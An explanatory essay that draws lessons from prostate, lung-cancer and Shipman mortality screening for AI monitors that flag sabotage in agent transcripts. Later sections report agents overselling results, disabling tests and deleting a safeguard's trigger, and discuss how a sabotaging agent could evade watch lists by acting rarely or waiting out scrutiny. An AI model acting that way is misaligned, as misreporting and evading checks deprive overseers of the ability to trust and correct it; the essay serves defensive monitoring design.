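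An AI company that reads only flagged transcripts also cannot see what its monitor misses, and the correction is even less reliable when sabotage is rare. With the strict threshold, the invented programme flags 3 of 10 sabotaged transcripts a week, a true sensitivity of 30%, and leaves 7 unflagged among nearly a million others. If reviewers also read 1,000 unflagged transcripts at random, they have a 99.3% chance of finding no sabotage, in which case the estimated sensitivity is 100%. If they find one case, the correction implies about 1,000 missed cases and a sensitivity of 0.3%. The prevention trial could measure misses with ordinary biopsies because about one man in seven with a normal PSA had cancer. Sabotage is too rare for that approach, so a company has to use synthetic attacks.

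### Correct diagnoses that help nobody

The UK National Screening Committee's *Screening for prostate cancer* (2025) distinguishes two harms. A false positive is a high PSA level in a man without cancer. Overdiagnosis is the correct detection of a cancer that would never have caused symptoms or shortened the man's life.

A biopsy usually shows that a false positive was false, though it causes some pain and worry and carries a risk of infection. In a case of overdiagnosis, the biopsy confirms the cancer, and the man may then have surgery or radiotherapy, which can leave him incontinent or impotent. He will never learn that he didn't need the treatment, and if he lives for another 20 years, he looks like one of the programme's successes. A more accurate test for cancer would remove the false positives but not the overdiagnosis, and could increase overdiagnosis by finding more tiny tumours.

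Researchers estimate overdiagnosis by comparing groups, because nobody can identify the individual patients who were overdiagnosed. The European screening trial, which began in 1993, has the longest follow-up of these comparisons. *European Study of Prostate Cancer Screening* (Roobol, de Vos and colleagues, 2025) reports on 162,236 men aged 55 to 69, whom the trial randomly assigned to be invited for repeated PSA tests or not invited. After a median of 23 years, deaths from prostate cancer were 13% lower in the invited group and diagnoses were 30% higher.

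That works out at one death prevented for every 456 men invited and every 12 extra men diagnosed. The data are compatible with anything from 306 to 943 invitations and from 8 to 26 extra diagnoses per death prevented.

Breast screening compares well with this. In 2012 the UK's Independent Panel on Breast Cancer Screening estimated that inviting 10,000 women for 20 years from the age of 50 would prevent 43 deaths and overdiagnose 129 cancers. That is one death prevented for about every 235 women invited, and three women overdiagnosed for each death prevented. The breast and prostate ratios aren't strictly equivalent, because some of the 12 extra men would have been diagnosed eventually, but the gap is too large for that to be the only reason.

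### Why the estimates vary

Screening finds cancers early, so at first the group invited for screening has many extra diagnoses that the control group will later match. The reduction in deaths takes even longer to appear, because prostate cancer usually kills slowly. At nine years, the European trial had 48 extra diagnoses for each death averted, according to *A Review of Modern Imaging Landscape for Prostate Cancer*. The figure fell to 18 at 16 years and 12 at 23 years.

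Most of the latest improvement came from an increase in deaths averted. Between 16 and 23 years of follow-up, deaths averted rose from about 1.6 to 2.2 per 1,000 men invited, while extra diagnoses fell only from about 29 to 26. If most of the extra diagnoses had been cancers that would have been found later without screening, the number of extra diagnoses should have fallen much further by now.

Overdiagnosis estimates also depend on the denominator. For the same number of overdiagnosed women, the breast panel's estimate was 11% of all the cancers that invited women would have over the rest of their lives, but 19% of those diagnosed during the screening years.

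Overdiagnosis also depends on men's age and how intensively they are tested. An older man is more likely to die of something else before a slow cancer troubles him. The UK committee's model predicts that half of the cancers found by screening at age 60 would be overdiagnosed, as would 44% of those found by testing Black men every year from 55 to 60. If Black men were tested every four years from 50 to 62, the model predicts 571 extra cancers diagnosed and 7 to 11 fewer deaths over 15 years. That is 52 to 82 extra diagnoses per death averted, several times the European trial's figure at a similar point. The model and the trial have different starting points, since the model covers screening in today's UK and the trial began in 1993. An overdiagnosis rate therefore means little without its age group, follow-up period and comparison.

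### MRI before biopsy

In the older trials, a high PSA led straight to a systematic biopsy, in which a doctor took 10 to 12 samples spread across the prostate. This could miss a dangerous tumour or hit a harmless one by chance. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) can now serve as a second stage after a high PSA. *Ongoing and completed clinical trials on prostate cancer screening using MRI* (Wallström, Jäderling and colleagues, 2026) reports that MRI is very sensitive to cancers likely to matter and misses many low-grade ones. Missing low-grade cancers is useful here because the aim is to find the cancers that matter, not every cancer.

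The Swedish trial Göteborg-2 tested this on men aged 50 to 60. Every man with a PSA of 3 or more had an MRI scan. In the reference group, these men also had a systematic biopsy whatever the scan showed, plus extra samples from any suspicious areas. In the other group, doctors took samples only from suspicious areas, so men with clear scans had no biopsy. *Prostate cancer screening with PSA and MRI followed by targeted biopsy only* (Hugosson, Månsson and colleagues, 2022) reports the first-round results.

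| First round | MRI-targeted biopsy only | Systematic biopsy as well |
|---|---|---|
| Men screened | 11,986 | 5,994 |
| Low-grade cancers (Gleason 6) | 66 (0.6%) | 72 (1.2%) |
| Higher-grade cancers found only by systematic biopsy | Not looked for | 10 |

At the reference group's rates, the larger group would have had about 144 low-grade diagnoses. It had 66, so the change avoided about 78. By the same reasoning, the change delayed the discovery of about 20 higher-grade cancers. The 10 in the reference group were all intermediate-risk and mostly small, and doctors watched them instead of treating them at once.

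The benefit grew with repeated screening. *Results after Four Years of Screening for Prostate Cancer* (2024) reports that the MRI-targeted group had 51% fewer low-grade diagnoses in the first round and 75% fewer in later ones. It also had 16% fewer higher-grade diagnoses, though chance could explain that difference. The MRI-targeted group had 15 advanced or high-risk cancers, and the other group had 23. A higher number in the MRI-targeted group would have been the clearest warning that the scans were missing important cancers. Follow-up was only about four years, so the trial cannot yet show the effect on deaths.

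Finland's ProScreen trial adds another blood test between PSA and MRI. Wallström and colleagues describe what its researchers expect for 1,000 men:

| Stage | Men remaining |
|---|---|
| PSA of 3 or more | 100 |
| Second blood test also raised | 70 |
| Suspicious MRI scan, leading to biopsy | 35 |
| Cancer likely to matter | 17 |

About one in six men with a raised PSA has a cancer likely to matter, compared with about half of those who go on to have a biopsy. In its first round, ProScreen found one extra significant cancer for every 196 men and one extra low-grade cancer for every 909.

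The second test also needs a threshold, and the best one may depend on the patient's age. Radiologists rate scans on a five-point scale, and most trials take samples at 3 or above. In a German trial of screening at age 45, that cut-off had a specificity of only 28%, because younger men's prostates often look abnormal on a scan. Raising the cut-off to 4 increased specificity to 88%. Only 33 of the 23,411 men screened had a significant cancer, so the lower cut-off could find few additional cases.

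### Watching instead of treating

Doctors can also reduce the harm of an unneeded diagnosis after making it. Under active surveillance, a man with a low-risk cancer has regular tests and is treated only if the cancer seems to be progressing. *Task Force to Revisit Prostate Cancer Screening Recommendations* (Lin, 2023) reports that immediate surgery or radiotherapy saved no more lives than active surveillance over 15 years.

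Putting men under surveillance instead of treating them immediately reduces, but does not eliminate, the harm from a flag that is correct but unimportant. Under the cost rule, this justifies a looser cut-off. Replying to readers, Cancer Research UK's staff cite a trial in which about 60% of men under surveillance had treatment within 15 years. They first presented this as overtreatment. A reader objected that many of those cancers must have progressed, and the charity's evidence team agreed that treatment after progression does not automatically count as overtreatment. But some men ask for treatment because they find it hard to live with an untreated cancer, and surveillance does not remove that difficulty.

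### Different recommendations from similar evidence

The US Preventive Services Task Force opposed PSA screening in 2012 and partly reversed its position in 2018. In *Screening for Prostate Cancer*, the Task Force leaves the decision to each man aged 55 to 69 and tells clinicians not to screen men who express no preference for it. It began work on an update in 2023.

In November 2026, the American Cancer Society went further and began advising a PSA test every two years for average-risk men aged 50 to 69 and earlier testing for men at high risk, according to Scripps News' *American Cancer Society changes prostate cancer screening guidelines* (2026). Leiser's *Guideline recommends regular prostate cancer screening for men* (2026) says average-risk men are typically those who are not Black and have no family history of the disease.

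The UK National Screening Committee reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Its *Minutes published of UK NSC March 2026 meeting* (2026) recommends a test every two years only for men aged 45 to 61 who have both a harmful variant of the BRCA2 gene and a family history of certain cancers, and advises against screening other men. The government accepted this for England in June and expects to start screening in 2027. The committee will keep its model open to new evidence, including results from TRANSFORM, a UK trial of several screening methods that plans to recruit about half a million men.

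By the European trial's results, and leaving false alarms aside, screening is worthwhile if the harm of an average extra diagnosis is less than a twelfth of the benefit of averting a death. People can reasonably differ on whether the harm is that small, so the results alone cannot settle the disagreement. MRI reduces the number of unneeded diagnoses and surveillance reduces the harm of each, so both have strengthened the case for screening since the trial began.

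The UK committee also chose its target group by how dangerous the cancers are, not just how common they are. Screening Black men would probably find more cancers per man than screening everyone, but the committee was unsure whether this would do more good than harm. The committee dropped carriers of BRCA1, a gene related to BRCA2, from its draft because the evidence of fast-growing cancers was consistent only for BRCA2.

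### Real but minor misconduct in coding agents

An AI monitor can also correctly flag a fault that hardly matters. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), the research organisation Transluce measured how common such faults are across 8,600 real coding sessions. Some sessions came from its own staff and the rest from *SWE-chat*, a public collection of open-source developers' work with agents.

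A Claude model judged each session for two kinds of misconduct. Overselling means giving the user a better picture of the work than the evidence supports, for example by reporting that tests passed when the agent never ran them. Monitor evasion means weakening a check on the work without permission, for example by disabling tests or skipping a required review. The judge called a case severe if the consequences were serious or the conduct was blatant, and a second model challenged the severe verdicts.

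| Sessions | Overselling | Severe overselling | Monitor evasion | Severe monitor evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 34.7% | 1.8% | 14.7% | 1.9% |
| Transluce's own | 5.7% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.0% |

Even the severe cases were mostly not sabotage in the usual sense. Transluce found that agents often evaded checks out of overeagerness, reasoning that a change was too small to need the full procedure. In one session, a safeguard blocked an agent from editing code directly, and the agent deleted the safeguard's trigger.

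One SWE-chat user accounted for 41 severe evasion cases, almost half of the total, possibly because that user had written unusually explicit review rules and an agent can only evade checks that exist. A company that moved its reviewers to the teams with the most frequent evasion flags might therefore end up watching its most careful teams. It would do better to follow the UK committee and ask where misconduct would be most dangerous.

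### Reviewing minor faults or counting them

The main argument for keeping these flags away from reviewers is that they would far outnumber the flags for sabotage. At the lower rates from Transluce's own sessions, the invented programme's million weekly transcripts would include about 57,000 cases of overselling, 1,000 of them severe, and 10 cases of sabotage. Suppose a monitor flagged only the severe overselling and the sabotage, never made a mistake, and gave them all the same score. All 1,010 flags would be correct, but reviewers who drew 50 at random each week would still find only one case of sabotage every two weeks on average.

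There is still a good argument for looking for minor faults. An overdiagnosed cancer by definition does no harm, whereas an engineer who believes a false test report may release broken code. An agent that habitually disables tests also removes a check that might have caught sabotage. Minor faults are also common enough to measure. If overselling rose from 5.7% to 8% with a new model, samples of 2,000 transcripts from each version would usually reveal the increase, though they would almost certainly contain no sabotage.

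It is unclear whether a rise in overselling would warn of sabotage. Doctors know how often low-grade prostate cancers progress because they have followed patients for decades, but Transluce's study does not follow models in that way. More overselling might only mean that developers had given their agents harder work. Transluce warns against using its data to compare models, because developers used the models for different tasks.

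The two views conflict only if a person has to review every fault that is counted. A company can have a model record minor faults and track their rate, which takes some computing but uses none of the 50 review places. This would work like active surveillance, with a person stepping in when something changes, such as an agent repeating a fault after a correction or several agents disabling the same security check. The second stage of the monitor should then rank flags by possible harm, as MRI does, and by how likely it is that the agent did something wrong.

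Such a ranking can mistake a serious case for a minor one, which matters more for agents than for tumours because an agent may try to look harmless. Transluce's judge rated a case severe only when the transcript contained strong evidence, so a false claim that tests passed could get the same minor label whether the agent was careless or hiding a flaw it had planted. Reading a few randomly chosen minor cases each week would reveal a common grading error, but it would almost never turn up a single deliberate case among 57,000.

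## Lung-cancer screening: a repeat scan before an alarm

Prostate programmes now follow a suspicious blood test with a different kind of test. In lung screening, doctors can also repeat the same scan a few months later, because a dangerous cancer usually grows in that time and a scar does not. One large trial treated a suspicious spot as an alarm, while another called for a repeat scan for the same kind of spot.

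### The 4 mm rule

A low-dose CT scan uses X-rays to build a three-dimensional picture of the lungs. In smokers it often shows nodules, small spots that could be cancer but are usually scars or harmless lymph nodes. The US National Lung Screening Trial enrolled 53,454 current and former heavy smokers, nearly all aged 55 to 74, and randomly assigned them to three yearly CT scans or three yearly chest X-rays. A CT scan counted as positive if it showed any nodule at least 4 mm across, except those with calcium deposits, which are usually harmless.

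*Reduced Lung-Cancer Mortality with Low-Dose Computed Tomographic Screening* (National Lung Screening Trial Research Team, 2011) reports that 24.2% of the CT scans were positive and 96.4% of those positives were false. Over three years, 39% of the CT group had at least one positive scan. Even so, the CT group had 20% fewer deaths from lung cancer than the X-ray group, or one death prevented for every 320 people screened.

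Most false alarms led to nothing worse than more scans. But of the 17,053 with complete records, 457 led to an invasive procedure, including 164 chest operations, and 12 people had a major complication.

The trial also gave an early hint that waiting to see whether a nodule changes could reduce false alarms. In the third year, radiologists could clear a nodule that had stayed the same since the first year. The share of scans that were positive fell from 27.9% in the second year to 16.8% in the third, and the share of positive scans that turned out to be cancer rose from 2.4% to 5.2%.

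### A higher size limit

In 2014 the American College of Radiology released Lung-RADS, a set of rules for reporting these scans. According to *Performance of Lung-RADS in different target populations*, it raised the limit for a first scan from 4 mm at the widest point to an average diameter of 6 mm. In *Performance of Lung-RADS in the National Lung Screening Trial*, Pinsky, Gierada and colleagues (2015) applied the new rules to the trial's old results.

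| Scans | False-positive rate, trial rule | False-positive rate, Lung-RADS | Sensitivity, trial rule | Sensitivity, Lung-RADS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 26.6% | 12.8% | 93.5% | 84.9% |
| Later | 21.8% | 5.3% | 93.8% | 78.6% |

These rates imply about 11,600 fewer false alarms across the whole trial. Lung-RADS would have missed 86 cancers that the trial's rule caught, according to 2 Minute Medicine, so the change avoids about 135 false alarms for each extra cancer missed. That may be a poor trade if most of the false alarms led only to another scan. *The pros and cons of lung cancer screening* cites an estimate that Lung-RADS would prevent only about a quarter of the invasive procedures that false positives cause, presumably because doctors seldom operated on the smallest nodules.

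Patients with the 86 cancers survived about as well as those whose cancers Lung-RADS would have caught. This is weak reassurance, because the trial's looser rule had flagged those 86 cancers at the time. The patients' survival doesn't show what would have happened if doctors had found the cancers a year later.

### NELSON's third result

*Management of Lung Nodules Detected by Volume CT Scanning* (van Klaveren, Oudkerk and colleagues, 2009) describes how the Dutch-Belgian trial NELSON classified scans as negative, positive or indeterminate. Software measured the volume of each solid nodule, and the largest one determined the result of the first scan.

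| Volume | Approximate diameter | Result | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 mm³ | Under 4.6 mm | Negative | Routine scan a year later |
| 50 to 500 mm³ | 4.6 to 9.8 mm | Indeterminate | Repeat scan after three months |
| Over 500 mm³ | Over 9.8 mm | Positive | Referral to a chest physician |

At the repeat scan, an increase in volume of less than 25% did not count as growth, because two scans of the same nodule on the same day could differ by 20% to 25%. For a nodule that had grown, the software calculated how long it would take to double in volume:

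doubling time = days between scans × ln 2 / ln(second volume / first volume)

The result was positive if the nodule's volume doubled in under 400 days, and negative if it grew more slowly. For example, a nodule that grew from 100 to 130 mm³ in 90 days would have a doubling time of about 238 days, so the patient would go to a chest physician.

At the next yearly scan, a nodule already on record counted as positive if its doubling time was under 400 days and negative if it was over 600 days. A doubling time of 400 to 600 days meant another scan a year later. New nodules went through the size rules again, with a repeat scan after six weeks if they were indeterminate.

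At three months, the result in most cases depends on the 25% rule, because a nodule that doubles every 400 days grows by only 17% in 90 days, which is within the measurement error. In a year the same nodule grows by 88%, so the result depends on the 400-day rule.

In the first round, 1,451 of 7,557 people had an indeterminate result. *Short-term health-related quality of life consequences in a lung cancer CT screening* quotes the letter they received, which said that such a spot was usually a small scar or minor inflammation. The repeat scan was negative for 1,341 of them and positive for 77, and the other 33 did not have one. Another 119 people were positive on the first scan, which brought the total to 196 positives, of whom 70 had lung cancer. If every indeterminate result had counted as an alarm, there would have been 1,570 alarms.

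de Koning, van der Aalst and colleagues (2020), in *Reduced Lung-Cancer Mortality with Volume CT Screening in a Randomized Trial*, give the results for the 13,195 men in the trial. Those in the screening group had up to four scans over five and a half years.

| Result | US trial | NELSON, men |
|---|---|---|
| Indeterminate scans | No such category | 9.2% |
| Positive scans | 24.2% | 2.1% |
| Share of positives that were lung cancer | 3.6% | 43.5% |
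| Reduction in lung-cancer deaths | 20%, compared with chest X-rays | 24%, compared with no screening |

Part of the difference in positive scans comes from how the trials labeled results. About half of the US positives led to another CT scan, and these would often have been classed as indeterminate in NELSON. NELSON's first scans were positive or indeterminate in 20.8% of people, not far below the 27.3% with positive scans in the US trial. The larger gain came in later rounds, when radiologists could compare the new scan with an earlier one.

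Screening that included a wait reduced deaths from lung cancer, with far fewer referrals. The death rates don't show that waiting saves more lives, because the trials enrolled different people and compared CT with different alternatives. Among NELSON men who met the US trial's entry criteria, lung-cancer deaths fell by 18%, but the data were compatible with anything from a 36% fall to a 5% rise.

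### Why waiting worked

A scar and an early cancer can be the same size, so no size cutoff separates them. With a second scan, radiologists can see whether the nodule has changed. Of the nodules in people with indeterminate results, 22% had disappeared by the repeat scan and another 47% had not grown.

The delay also did little harm. A 6 mm cancer that doubles in volume every 100 days grows by 87% in volume in 90 days, but its diameter reaches only 7.4 mm. Doctors can usually still treat a cancer of that size. The example also shows why NELSON measured volume. The nodule's diameter grew by only 1.4 mm, so it would count as stable under Lung-RADS, which defines growth as an increase of more than 1.5 mm in diameter.

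Only four people without a positive result in the first round were found to have lung cancer within a year of it. All four cancers had already spread widely. Three came from new nodules, so no rule about existing nodules could have caught them. The fourth had been visible in the first round, but its doubling time at the three-month scan was over 600 days.

Those four misses give a sensitivity of 94.6%, but this figure excludes early cancers that stayed hidden for more than a year. *Stage‐ and histology‐specific sensitivity for the detection of lung cancer*, a modelling study of NELSON, estimates that the first scan caught only 41% of the earliest-stage adenocarcinomas, a common type of lung cancer, and that later rounds caught 71%.

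Over the whole NELSON trial, 44 men had a cancer diagnosed between scans (an interval cancer), while screening found cancers in 203. *Ensuring radiology reporting quality across a national lung cancer screening program* (Babar, Selby and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of NELSON's interval cancers, which found that radiologists had overlooked or misread half of them and that another 35% were not visible on the previous scan. That leaves about 15% for all other causes, including mistakes in applying the rules, so waiting for a repeat scan probably caused few of the misses.

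The 400-day limit also excluded some real cancers by design, because many specialists thought slower-growing ones were overdiagnosed. Some overdiagnosis may have remained. Ten years after the trial began, the screened men had 40 more lung cancers than the unscreened men, or 19.7% of the cancers that screening found. A year later the excess was 18, or 8.9%, and it may shrink further.

### The indeterminate result in England

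England's national programme, which began in 2019, uses the same three results. People with indeterminate nodules have repeat scans at 3 and 12 months, while those with nothing to follow up return after two years. *Implementation of the NHS England Lung Cancer Screening Programme over 5 years* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) reports how many cancers each scan found in the programme's first areas.

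| Scan | People scanned | Cancers found | People scanned per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 74,202 | 890 | 83 |
| Three months | 9,995 | 135 | 74 |
| 12 months | 6,689 | 70 | 96 |
| 24 months | 24,933 | 36 | 693 |

The repeat scans at three and 12 months found 17% of all the cancers. They were also much more likely to find cancer than the 24-month scans, most of which were routine. This difference is somewhat exaggerated because the cancer records ended seven months before the scan records, so they missed some cancers found by the latest scans.

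By May 2026 the programme had found 10,678 lung cancers, more than three-quarters of them at stage 1 or 2, according to NHS England's *Supermarket scans spotting thousands of cancers* (2026). Finding cancers early does not prove that fewer people will die, and HQIP's *Lung cancer* (2026), a national audit, found no fall yet in the share of patients diagnosed after an emergency. Lee and colleagues lack the data to calculate the programme's false-positive rate, so nobody can yet compare it with NELSON's.

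A 2025 revision of the English protocol did not substantially change the programme. *Recommendations for Implementing Lung Cancer Screening with Low-Dose Computed Tomography in Europe* proposes lower size limits for new nodules, with a repeat scan from 30 mm³ and referral from 200 mm³, because a new nodule is more likely to be cancer than one of the same size on a first scan. This follows the cost rule, which sets a lower threshold when the base rate is higher.

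England's programme also expects radiologists to call between 11% and 20% of routine scans indeterminate and to refer fewer than 7% of all scans because of a nodule. The upper limit on indeterminate results stops radiologists from ordering a repeat scan for every doubtful case, and the lower limit may reveal those who overlook nodules. The referral limit is too loose to have much effect. At the company that reads about 85% of the programme's scans, Babar and colleagues found that radiologists referred 2.7% of scans on average, and none of the 136 they studied exceeded 7%.

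### When an AI monitor can wait

An AI company could similarly put moderately suspicious transcripts on a watch list and wait for more evidence before raising an alarm. Unlike a lung nodule, a finished transcript doesn't change over time, so the company has to monitor further work from the same source, such as the same model working on the same project with the same instructions.

In the invented programme, the original monitor flags 80% of sabotaged transcripts and 1% of innocent ones, which produces about 10,000 false flags a week. Each flag could put the project on a watch list, and a reviewer would see the project only if the monitor flagged at least three of its next 20 transcripts. If errors are independent, an innocent project would have about a 0.1% chance of reaching a reviewer after each flag, so there would be about 10 false referrals a week.

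| What the agent does after the first flag | Chance that a reviewer sees the project |
|---|---|
| Sabotages a quarter of its transcripts | 82% |
| Sabotages one transcript in 100 | 0.5% |
| Never sabotages again | 0.1% |

The watch list works well against frequent sabotage but is useless against a single act. If an agent copies secret files once and then behaves normally, it will look innocent in its next 20 transcripts. Only a monitor that blocks the action could prevent that harm. The case in the second row resembles the slow-growing cancer that NELSON missed. Twenty transcripts are too few to distinguish a flag rate of 1.8% from the usual 1%, so the company would have to watch for much longer, perhaps with a sequential test.

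Whether to wait also depends on how much damage the delay allows. Reviewing every flag from the original monitor costs about $125,000 for each real case. If a watch list would clear nearly all the false flags, immediate review is worth the money only when waiting would add more than about $125,000 in damage per real case. An agent that gradually weakens a project's tests might do less damage than that in a few days, but one that steals a model could do far more.

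With only 50 review places, though, most flags would get no review without a watch list. The company could send its most alarming flags straight to reviewers, as NELSON did with nodules over 500 mm³, and watch the rest. It should choose the urgent ones by possible harm as well as by score, because reviewers can't wait for a second attempt to copy a model's files, even if the first looks only moderately suspicious.

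Flags on harmless work will also cluster. If a security team legitimately writes attack code and the monitor flags a fifth of its transcripts, the three-in-20 rule would send the project to a reviewer 79% of the time. Comparing the project with its own past would help, because a steady flag rate suggests harmless work, much as a spot that doesn't change between lung scans suggests a scar. But an agent that had sabotaged the project from the start would also have a steady rate, so reviewers need to examine a project properly once before they treat its usual rate as harmless.

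Even a proper examination can miss a cancer. In NELSON's first round, 126 people had a positive scan but were not then diagnosed with lung cancer. All of them stayed in the programme, and 10 were later found to have lung cancer that seemed to come from the same suspicious nodule. A company could likewise keep a project on the watch list after a reviewer dismisses a flag on it.

A tumour cannot react to the scanning schedule, but an agent that knows about the watch list might behave well for 20 transcripts and then resume its sabotage. The company could make this harder by keeping the list secret from its agents and varying how long a project stays on it. Even then, an agent that sabotages rarely enough would look much like an innocent one.

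## Monitoring doctors' death rates after the Shipman murders

The English family doctor Harold Shipman murdered patients for 23 years, and almost every death looked ordinary. According to Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues (2012), in *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation*, he killed more than 200 people, most of them elderly, and police caught him only because he badly forged a will. A public inquiry later examined whether statistics could have exposed him sooner.

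### Ordinary deaths, unusual total

*Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) describes one of the murders. In January 1986 Shipman visited an 81-year-old woman at home because she had a bad chest. Her family found her dead on the sofa. Sixteen years later, the inquiry concluded that he had killed her, almost certainly with an injection of the opioid diamorphine. She was the 65th of 215 confirmed and 45 probable victims.

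The total number of deaths among Shipman's patients was much more suspicious than any single death. In 2001 Richard Baker compared the death certificates Shipman had signed with those signed by other local doctors. Among patients over 64 who died at home or in Shipman's practice, Baker estimated 224 more deaths than expected. The inquiry later confirmed almost exactly that number of victims in the same age group.

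Baker made that comparison after Shipman's arrest. A regulator monitoring deaths as they happened would have to test the figures repeatedly, and false alarms would accumulate as they do with repeated mammograms, so the regulator would need a test that corrects for the repetition.

### Wald's sequential test

The statistician Abraham Wald developed such a test during the Second World War, when inspectors needed to judge batches of goods from as few samples as possible. His sequential probability ratio test compares two explanations after every observation. For an AI agent, these could be sabotage and innocent work. Let Lᵢ be the likelihood ratio of step i, which is above 1 if the step points to sabotage. The test adds up the logarithms:

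S = ln L₁ + ln L₂ + … + ln Lₙ

With α as the false-alarm rate per run and β as the share of sabotaged runs that the test clears, the rule is:

- raise an alarm if S reaches ln((1 − β) / α);
- clear the run if S falls to ln(β / (1 − α));
- otherwise, look at the next step.

The upper limit keeps false alarms rare because any run that reaches it is at least (1 − β) / α times as probable under sabotage as under innocent behavior.

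Suppose α is 0.0001 and β is 0.2. The upper limit is then ln 8,000, or about 9.0, and the lower limit is about −1.6. A step that is five times as likely under sabotage as without it adds 1.6 to the total, which is not enough to justify an alarm alone. Five such steps bring the total to 8.0, and a sixth takes it over the upper limit.

Even then, the agent probably hasn't sabotaged anything. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, evidence that just reaches the limit raises the chance of sabotage to about 7%. The six steps go slightly past the limit and raise the chance to 14%. In the invented programme, running one test per transcript would produce about 100 false alarms and 8 real ones a week, and reviewers can read only half of that total.

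Making the test stricter delays an alarm only slightly if more evidence is on its way. Cutting α to 0.00001 raises the upper limit by only 2.3, which two more such steps would supply. By contrast, when an alarm depends on a threshold for one score, that score has to provide all the evidence.

### Charts that never clear anyone

Wald's test clears innocent runs quickly, which is a drawback when sabotage may start late. In the example, a first step that is five times as likely in innocent work as in sabotage is just enough to reach the lower limit. An agent could therefore be cleared after one careful step and then sabotage the rest of the run.

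Dropping the lower limit does not solve the problem, because a long spell of good behaviour could push the total far below zero. Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues warn against methods that let a hospital "build up credit" in this way. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart prevents it by never letting the total fall below zero:

Xₜ = max(0, Xₜ₋₁ + ln Lₜ)

*Debate*, an article on monitoring surgeons, gives the scores for individual patients. If a patient has a 2% risk of death and the chart is designed to detect a doubling of the odds of death, a death adds 0.67 to the surgeon's score and a survival subtracts 0.02. One death therefore outweighs more than 30 survivals, but the score of a surgeon with a normal death rate still tends to drift back towards zero.

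A CUSUM chart never clears a doctor, so even an innocent one will eventually trigger an alarm. The designer therefore chooses an average time to a false alarm instead of a false-alarm rate per run. The chart in effect starts a new Wald test at every step. With an upper limit of ln 8,000, each test has at most a 1 in 8,000 chance of a false alarm, so the average wait for one is at least 8,000 steps. If each transcript had its own chart and 100 actions, up to 1.25% of innocent transcripts would raise an alarm, compared with about 0.01% under a single Wald test with the same upper limit.

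For death rates, the usual version uses a standardised score z, which measures how many standard deviations a doctor's deaths are above the expected number. If δ is the increase the chart is designed to detect, each period adds

δ × (z − δ/2)

With δ set at 2, the total rises only when z is above 1. Suggested limits are 3 for an alert and 5 for an alarm.

Thomas reports in *Could maths have caught Shipman?* that Shipman had about 10 more deaths a year than expected in the early 1990s, an average z of 1.7. At that rate the chart would rise by 1.4 a year, passing 3 in the third year, after about 30 excess deaths, and 5 in the fourth, after about 40. In 1998, when he had nearly 40 excess deaths and an average z of 6.6, the chart would have passed both levels within one year.

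### When Shipman would have been flagged

In *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests* (2003), Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues applied Wald's test to deaths among Shipman's patients aged 65 and over from 1979 to 1997. The test could have raised an alarm in 1985 or not until 1997, depending on the source of the data and the doctors they compared him with. About three-quarters of his confirmed and probable victims died after 1985, so the choice of data and comparison group mattered far more than fine adjustments to the alarm threshold. The 1985 alarm is only theoretical, because nobody was collecting death rates for individual family doctors.

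The inquiry commissioned a more realistic trial from Imperial College London. *Following Shipman* (Aylin, Best and colleagues, 2003) charted deaths from 1993 to 1999 among the patients of 1,009 family doctors in five English health authorities. The researchers linked the national death register to practices' patient lists, according to Digital Health's *Data Improvements Essential to Make GP Monitoring Work* (2003).

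The available data allowed only a crude adjustment for the kinds of patients each doctor had. The trial sorted patients into three broad age bands (up to 64, 65 to 74, and 75 or over) and could not adjust for sex (Billett, Kendall and Old, 2005, *An investigation into GPs with high patient mortality rates*). Even after the age adjustment, patient death rates varied more than 30-fold between doctors. Aylin and colleagues therefore widened the range of variation that counted as normal on the charts.

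| Increase the chart was designed to detect | Doctors flagged, including Shipman | Other doctors flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 33 | 32 |
| 4 standard deviations | 12 | 11 |

Aylin and colleagues put the first chart's detection rate at 97% and its false-alarm rate at 5%. If the charts flagged the same shares of the roughly 27,000 family doctors in England and Wales as they did in the study, the first would flag about 880 and the stricter one about 320.

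A witness statement to the Thirlwall Inquiry, a later public inquiry into baby deaths at an English hospital, says the stricter chart would have flagged Shipman about 18 months before anyone raised concerns. It adds that the flag alone would not have shown that he was a murderer.

### The innocent doctors

The inquiry asked local health bodies to investigate the 11 other doctors flagged by the stricter chart. Billett and colleagues examined five of them, all in West Sussex, for the year in which each had crossed the limit. In those years, 257 of the five doctors' patients died, about 110 more than expected. A finer adjustment for age and sex did not explain the excess.

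Nursing homes probably explained the high death rates. More than a third of the deaths happened in them, and the doctors with the largest shares of such deaths also had the highest death rates. People enter nursing homes because they are frail, so a doctor who looks after a large home will lose more patients than a colleague whose patients are the same age but healthier.

Two experienced family doctors then read the records of 153 patients whose death certificates the five doctors had signed. At least one reviewer would also have signed the certificate for 114 of the patients, and neither was sure about the other 39. Billett and colleagues attributed the uncertainty to missing information in the records and found no evidence of poor care.

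That conclusion is reasonable, but the evidence could not have ruled out every murder. Shipman's victims were also elderly people whose deaths seemed natural, and sparse notes could be a sign of a concealed crime as easily as of bad filing. The reviewers knew whose records they were reading and had no records from unflagged doctors for comparison. Billett and colleagues also noted that care in nursing homes can be poor, so a "nursing-home effect" may explain where people died without showing that their deaths were unavoidable.

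The work was slow and expensive even for five doctors, but in 2004 the inquiry recommended a national system for monitoring death rates among family doctors' patients. The UK Government's *Safeguarding Patients* (2007) said that death rates for whole practices might have only limited use. A pilot in Northern Ireland had found practices with unusual rates, but there was a reasonable explanation for each one.

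Pooling doctors into practices also makes a killer harder to detect. Suppose Shipman had shared a practice with three innocent doctors who had equally long patient lists and independent variation in deaths. His 10 extra deaths a year would have raised the practice's z by 0.85 instead of 1.7. With δ set at 2, the chart would not have risen on average.

### Thousands of hospital charts

Hospitals in England did get a national system, in which a regulator ran many charts at once. Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues describe one version that could follow about 1,200 patient groups at each of 160 hospital trusts, the bodies that run public hospitals. That makes nearly 200,000 possible charts, though the regulator combined some of the smaller groups.

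The designers tried to control the false discovery rate, the share of alarms that are false, because with so many charts, trying to avoid even one false alarm would make each chart almost useless. They found that keeping this rate below 10% usually meant raising an alarm only for results with a probability of about 1 in 1,000 under normal performance, so they set the limit there.

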